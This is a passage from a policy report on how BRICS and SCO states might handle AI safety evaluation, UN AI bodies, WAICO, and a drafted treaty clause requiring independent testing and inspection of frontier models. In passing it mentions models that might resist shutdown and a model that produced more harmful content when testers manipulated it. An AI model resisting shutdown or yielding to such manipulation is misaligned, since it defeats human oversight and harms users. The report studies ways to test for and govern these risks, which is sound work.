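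All of these are still proposals. If BRICS adopted them, it would gain a common set of tests and more people able to run them. An emergency platform could also become the first channel in either bloc for reporting AI incidents.

However, the plan is mainly about ordinary faults. Jiang justifies the security guidelines by pointing to biased training data, algorithmic discrimination and vulnerable systems. Russian data-storage rules and South African cloud audits would do little to show whether a model could design a pathogen or resist being shut down. The team does recommend joint research on loss of control, but in a separate proposal on standards and ethical norms.

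Certification could also backfire. Jiang wants members to recognise one another's technical guidelines for audits and risk assessments. If they also had to accept one another's certificates, a developer could have its model certified by the least demanding member and then sell it in all the others. To prevent this, members would need a minimum standard for testers as well as for models, and they would have to be willing to tell another government that its institute did not meet the standard.

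### Could national institutes do the work?

Supporters of the blocs can reply that BRICS and the SCO need no laboratory of their own, because national institutes could run the tests and share the results. The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes set a precedent in November 2024, when they jointly tested Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, without a treaty or a common laboratory. They belonged to a new network of ten institutes, none from a BRICS or SCO member.

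China is the best equipped of the blocs' members to do something similar. CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and has updated it regularly, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). In July 2025 it released ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable risk". CAICT has also reported that one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to manipulate it.

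These are real evaluations, and some of the results reflect badly on Chinese companies. But the published findings cover only part of frontier risk. The July 2025 ratings concerned the safety of models that write code. When CAICT tested R1 with the Chinese company Ant Group, it found that 6 per cent of the model's reasoning processes touched on "sensitive categories" and called this a content-security risk. Chinese tests also look for politically sensitive content, so a foreign partner would want to know what content this test had flagged.

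The programme also has weaknesses that would matter to other countries. Companies choose whether to register for the tests, so a developer with something to hide can avoid them. CAICT anonymises most of the results it reports, so a ministry in Brazil often could not tell whether a model it planned to buy had failed. ChinAI also points to an interview with Zhang Linghan, a Chinese legal scholar, on how China regulates frontier AI. The rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They depend mainly on researchers' ethics and on "timely reporting to the government". The duty to test models and act on the results therefore seems weak even in China.

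In its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, CAICT writes that AI systems are harder to test and assess than earlier technology, and that defences for them are still exploratory.

Other members have less testing experience, but some could supply what CAICT lacks. India's AI safety institute can draw on universities with expertise in the country's languages, and Brazil's data regulator collects reports of major algorithmic failures. At Bishkek, Uzbekistan proposed an open multilingual dataset for the SCO, which could help people write tests in Central Asian languages. These countries might not accept CAICT's findings alone, since it is a state institute that also helps Chinese AI companies expand abroad.

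They could start with a small trial. CAICT, India's institute and a university in a third country could each run the same tests on the same published Chinese model and compare their results. They might check whether its safeguards work as well in Hindi, Portuguese and Russian as in Chinese. The trial would need no agreement with a developer and only a modest number of chips, and it would produce few dangerous secrets. It would also show how far the three could trust one another's work before they tried anything harder, such as testing an unreleased model.

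## How the blocs would act in negotiations on a binding safety agreement

China, Russia and most other members of the two blocs have supported the UN's new bodies on AI, which can study and discuss the technology but not regulate it. Their response to binding rules is harder to predict. They have split in votes on military AI, and the closest precedent, a UN treaty on cybercrime, was adopted seven years after Russia's first draft. In those talks, Russia and its partners wanted every state to take part and opposed foreign enforcement on their own territory.

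### The UN Panel and the UN Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025. According to the UN's library record, it did so without a vote, so no member of either bloc forced one. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both bodies to non-military AI. BRICS leaders had set the same limit on their Rio guidelines.

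The Panel consists of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They could therefore report that a type of model is dangerous, but not tell governments to ban it. They may also write thematic briefs, and the resolution does not rule out one on loss of control. But the Assembly gave them no right to obtain models from developers and did not ask them to run tests.

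The Dialogue is a yearly meeting, lasting at most two days, of governments, companies, researchers and other groups. Its subjects include "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and "robust human oversight", along with capacity-building, human rights and open models. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a non-binding summary.

The second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, could go slightly further. Its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for both bodies, and the Assembly may then decide whether to continue them. If governments agreed that frontier models need outside evaluation, that would not bind any state, but it would give negotiators of a safety agreement some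 agreed wording to start from.

#### What the members said and did there

The day after the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, BRICS foreign ministers met in New York under India's chairmanship and backed AI governance under the UN with meaningful participation by developing countries, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). They asked for more on cybercrime and the misuse of digital technologies, calling for global norms and legal frameworks.

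No BRICS or SCO member voted against the 40 experts whom the UN Secretary-General had proposed for the Panel when the United States requested a recorded vote in February 2026, although some may have been among the 72 countries that did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia and China voted in favour, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

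China's representative then urged the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue", and Iran's said the voice of developing countries must be heard. In the UN's summary of the meeting, neither asked for work on dangerous abilities. Ukraine questioned the independence of Russia's nominee, citing the nominee's role in managing a large state-owned bank. Members of the two blocs are well represented among the experts. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists experts from Iran, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and the UAE, and there is at least one Chinese expert.

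That expert, Song Haitao, heads an AI research institute in Shanghai and spoke at the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, Song said that countries of the Global South generally lack the capacity for technical evaluation, safety audits and setting standards. This is more useful for a safety agreement than a general appeal for access, because it includes testing in what capacity-building should fund. Song also praised China's work through the UN and the benefits of open-source AI.

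China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, confined himself to access to AI. According to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), he wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance, with capacity-building as its focus. He defined digital sovereignty unusually, as the right to choose AI products independently, "without being coerced into taking sides". BRICS leaders had used the term to mean a state's right to make its own rules. Under Jia's definition, a country could admit foreign inspectors and remain sovereign, as long as no one forced it to buy American or Chinese products. But Jia was responding to American pressure over technology suppliers, and a Chinese diplomat negotiating inspections would hardly feel bound by his remark.

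Safety did come up in Geneva, where the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that any future agreement must put safety first, especially the safety of children, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The president of the General Assembly spoke about sexual deepfakes. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a meeting about the risks of the United States and China pulling further ahead of everyone else in technology. With that agenda, the blocs' members could speak about access for two days without having to address frontier models.

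#### The November vote

Agreement broke down in late November 2026 over a draft resolution from Russia. The United States and the European Union objected, but the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the vote as 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant gives 42. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

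The draft's reported content is mild. According to EconoTimes, it would confirm the UN as a place where governments can discuss civilian AI, and RAPSI says it supports the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. Kommersant quotes a passage on protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The European Union had welcomed the Panel's appointment nine months earlier, so it did not object to the Panel's existence. European governments may have objected to particular wording, to a larger role for the UN, or to Russia as sponsor.

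Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free from the "diktat" of certain countries and corporations. Belarus was the only other member of either bloc to co-sponsor it. The other sponsors were Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. China, India and Brazil did not co-sponsor the draft, though they may well have voted for it. A government that wanted wide support for a safety proposal would do better to find a sponsor other than Russia.

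### WAICO

The founding agreement of WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation, was signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, made up of the 29 countries that signed that day and eight that followed. Iran, one of the eight, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November China's legislature ratified the agreement and the foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026), which cites a ministry briefing. The organisation is not yet fully operating, as the ministry's spokesperson still spoke of getting it up and running.

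Thirteen of the sixteen undisputed members of the two blocs are on SESEC's list.

| | In WAICO | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Members of both blocs | China, Iran, Russia | India |
| BRICS only | Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, South Africa | Egypt, UAE |
| SCO only | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | None |

India's absence from the Shanghai-based organisation is unsurprising, since it had also stayed out of the SCO's 2025 AI statement. The UAE's absence is more surprising, because it has money and data centres and has signed texts on frontier risk. It may have stayed out because it depends on American chips.

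*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. A Council of members takes decisions and may create working groups, and a Secretariat carries out the decisions. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as building capacity, matching suppliers of AI with customers, and helping the UN to play a better role. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI. The members want AI to be safe and trustworthy, but none of these accounts mentions tests for dangerous abilities.

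For now WAICO mostly complements the UN bodies, because it is meant to run projects, which the Panel and the Dialogue cannot do. Guterres attended the launch and called it a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO and the UN bodies are most likely to compete over standards. The Dialogue is supposed to discuss how different countries' AI rules can work together, and WAICO could agree on this among its own members first. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, suggested much more than a supporting role for WAICO when he said in Shanghai that it could become a leading institution "shaping the future of global AI".

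WAICO would be poorly suited to host a global safety agreement, since neither the United States nor any European Union country is a member. It could still matter in the talks, because if its members agreed on a common position beforehand, China would come to the UN with the support of about a fifth of the General Assembly. WAICO could also contribute to safety with very little change to its mandate if its Council, which can create working groups, set one up to train evaluators.

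### Votes on military AI

Governments discuss military AI separately, mainly in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Its resolutions do not bind states, and most call for reports or further talks. A vote against one is a fairly strong sign of opposition, because a yes vote would have committed the state to so little.

| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstaining | Among those against |
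|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia, Belarus |
| Military AI in general, Assembly, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Russia, Belarus, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, First Committee, November 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 | Russia, United States |

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives another total, probably for the First Committee's vote in autumn 2026.

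BRICS and SCO members do not vote together. Russia opposed all four resolutions in the table, and few other states joined it. North Korea was the only other state to vote against the 2024 resolution on military AI, and five abstained. Even if all five belonged to BRICS or the SCO, most members of the two blocs neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

Their positions on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human input, are just as far apart. Pakistan and Brazil have long called for a treaty. India considers one premature, and in 2023 it voted with Russia and Belarus against the Assembly's first resolution on the subject. China says it supports a ban, but in a 2022 working paper it confined the ban to weapons that meet five conditions at once. One condition is that nobody can stop the weapon after starting it, so an army could escape the ban by fitting an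 off switch. If China defined frontier models as narrowly, it could support a limit in principle that covered almost no real model.

The nuclear vote is the closest of the four to frontier risk, because it concerns a catastrophe that a faulty AI system could help to cause. It mainly divided states that have nuclear weapons or an ally's nuclear protection from states that have neither. China had already accepted the main point in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China made that promise to one rival government, without any procedure for checking it.

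### From an SCO proposal to a UN treaty

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is the best example of how these states turn a draft into a treaty. The main earlier agreement was the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Russia, then a member of the Council, refused to join. It objected mainly to a provision that lets investigators obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, as long as someone with the legal authority to disclose the data consents.

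SCO members signed their own agreement on information security in 2009. In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a draft code of conduct for states on the same subject, and in 2015 all six countries then in the SCO submitted a revised version. The UN General Assembly never adopted it. Western governments feared that its language on sovereignty and on curbing harmful information would justify censorship.

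Russia then worked separately on cybercrime, an area where more governments had a practical need for help. It circulated a complete draft convention in 2017. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted by 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations. The United States and the European Union opposed this, but they took part once the talks had a mandate and tried to improve the text.

Russia proposed that the negotiating committee decide by simple majority. In 2021 the Assembly accepted a Brazilian amendment requiring a two-thirds majority when consensus failed, so Russia could no longer win with a majority like that of 2019. Negotiations began in February 2022, within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and ended in August 2024. On the last day Iran called for votes to remove several human-rights safeguards, but the votes failed. The Assembly adopted the convention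 without a vote on 24 December 2024.

Russia and its partners got most of all what they wanted in a treaty under the UN, open to every state, with an article on sovereignty that forbids one country to exercise police powers on another's territory. A government must request electronic evidence from abroad, and the other government may refuse if it believes the request threatens its sovereignty or security. The treaty covers about a dozen offences, such as illegal access to computers, online fraud and child sexual abuse material. Russia's draft had a much longer list, which included extremism, and Russia still hopes to add more offences through a protocol.

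Around 70 states signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime in Hanoi in October 2025, and it takes effect after 40 have ratified it. In Bishkek, the SCO's leaders called for joint efforts to get it signed and ratified, according to Xinhua's text of the declaration. In the same paragraph, they still asked for a voluntary code of conduct on information security, eleven years after its second draft.

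The cybercrime negotiations are a mixed precedent for a safety agreement. These states will work for years on a binding treaty that they want and accept a compromise at the end, and negotiations can still succeed after a bitterly divided first vote. But the cybercrime convention helps governments pursue criminals, which nearly all of them want to do anyway, while a safety agreement would restrain companies that their own governments are proud of. The convention also contains no inspections. The pace is a problem too, because negotiators who received a mandate in December 2026 and took as long as the cybercrime committee would finish in August 2031.

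### The American refusal

The United States has been more hostile to UN work on AI than any member of either bloc. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that it declared its opposition in the Security Council the day before the Dialogue's launch. In February 2026 its delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

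About a week later, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports. Kratsios argued that bureaucracy and central control would hold AI back. The next day the United States endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration, which created no body with authority.

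American officials are more open to talks with one government at a time. In addition to the dialogue with China on AI incidents, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a plan in May for a joint protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* cites the plan as evidence that the major powers are converging on the narrow question of catastrophic risk. The article also cites frontier-risk frameworks from China and the UAE, and guidance from India. These examples show agreement on which risks to worry about, but none of them lets one country check another's models.

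Resistance to a safety agreement could therefore come from the United States as well as from BRICS members. If negotiations opened at the UN tomorrow, China and Russia would probably attend and the United States might not. China would probably object later, when the talks reached inspection, and the United States could well object to inspection too.

### A worked example: outside evaluation with inspection

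Suppose a government proposed the following clause, which is invented for this example:

> Each Party shall ensure that evaluators independent of the developer test every AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for dangerous abilities before its release. International inspectors may enter any data centre to verify compliance.

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. California's law on frontier models uses the same threshold. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, about 8,000 chips would take a year to cross the threshold. India's public pool of 38,000 chips could do it in eleven weeks if all of them were H100s and the government used them for nothing else. Under the American export rule, a data centre's service to Chinese companies counts as "significant" from 760 chips.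 That many chips would take more than ten years to cross the threshold.

The threshold would therefore not affect most members' developers, and a diplomat could show Brazil with a simple calculation that it is not a disguised export control. But a very efficient developer could train a capable model while staying below the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which R1 is built, with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The parties would have to review the number often for this reason.

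#### What the blocs' texts offer

The table sets each part of the clause beside wording that the leaders have already accepted.

| Part of the clause | Wording in its favour | Wording against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Each Party shall" | SCO leaders want a legally binding treaty on weapons in space | SCO leaders' AI statement: cooperation on uses of AI "on a voluntary basis" |
| Independent evaluators | Rio: "independent audit mechanisms" | Those audits concern bias |
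| Computing threshold | None | Rio: every country's right to "develop" AI |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Rio: "long-term risks"; Bishkek: no misuse that endangers life | Rio: risks addressed "in accordance with national policies" |
| Before release | Rio: standards for safety "across the development process" | Rio: standards must not become "barriers to market entry" |
| International inspectors | Bishkek: support for the chemical weapons inspectorate | Rio: AI governance "under national regulatory frameworks" |
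| Any data centre | None | Rio: non-military AI only; Bishkek: states' sovereignty over the internet |

BRICS would probably accept the first sentence of the clause, because its leaders already accept independent audits in principle. They have also asked for "transparency over AI model inputs and outputs", which evaluators could hardly work without, although that request appears in a guideline on intellectual property.

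The word "voluntary" in the SCO statement is less of an obstacle to a binding agreement than it looks. In Geopolitechs' translation, it applies to joint work on AI applications and to investment, and India did not join the statement. The leaders never wrote that AI rules must be voluntary, though they have not asked for binding ones either.

Inspection would be the hard part to negotiate, because governments could cite the Rio wording on sovereignty and national frameworks against it. The best reply is that SCO leaders, in Bishkek, called for full compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention and reaffirmed their support for the organisation that enforces it. That organisation's inspectors visit private chemical plants in China, India and many other countries. Of the sixteen members of the two blocs, only Egypt is not a party to the treaty.

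Under the same convention, a member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any site on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council vote against it, though the host may cover equipment or restrict access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. No state has ever used this right, so nobody knows how China or Russia would react to such a demand. But both have ratified the convention, which makes it hard for them to argue that inspection as such violates sovereignty.

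The SCO leaders also wanted to explore creating an international body for biological security. They are evidently willing to consider new institutions for catastrophic dangers, at least when the danger is familiar.

#### A version that might pass

A reworded clause could keep the tests and give governments more control over who enters their territory:

> 1. Each Party shall require by national law that evaluators independent of the developer test every AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for dangerous abilities before its release. Models built and used only for military purposes are exempt.
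> 2. The Parties shall agree on the tests and jointly approve the evaluators. No developer has to give a model's weights to another Party.
> 3. Each Party shall report the results to the others, leaving out details that would help someone misuse the model.
> 4. A Party that doubts a report may request a visit. The host may protect commercial and military secrets, but must then offer another way to settle the doubt.
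> 5. Parties whose companies build such models shall train evaluators from developing countries and give them computing time for tests.
> 6. This clause places no limit on models below the threshold.

The opening words "under its national law" are meant to satisfy the sovereignty guideline, and the duty is still binding because every party must pass such a law. The military exception follows the Rio statement but is narrower, so the clause would still cover a model with both civilian and military uses. The fifth paragraph meets the demand for capacity-building in the form Song described in Geneva, and the sixth protects smaller developers from an expensive test.

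The concessions would weaken verification. If evaluators work only where the host government allows, a company could show them one model and release another. As a partial remedy, the evaluators could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number. An inspector could later check the fingerprint of the model in service without copying or reading the weights. Legitimate updates would change the code too, so developers would have to register each new version. A fingerprint would not help find a model that a company trained in secret. That would take information about chips and electricity use in large data centres, which the reworded clause provides for only when a party already has a suspicion.

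BRICS could probably adopt paragraphs 1, 5 and 6 in a declaration if one large member sponsored them. These paragraphs would require nothing of most members and would offer them training. India could propose the text with some credibility because it endorsed external evaluations at the Seoul summit. Paragraph 4 would be the most likely to be dropped, since Russia or China could block it.

In a UN negotiation under the two-thirds rule that Brazil secured in 2021, paragraph 4 could stay in the text despite such an objection. But the result might be a treaty with inspections that neither China nor the United States joins, and it would cover hardly any frontier models. It would probably be better for Washington and Beijing to agree first on visits to each other's developers, perhaps beginning with the incidents they have already promised to discuss. Other countries could then join on the terms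 of paragraph 5. The Gulf states would be the most important to bring in early because they have large data centres.
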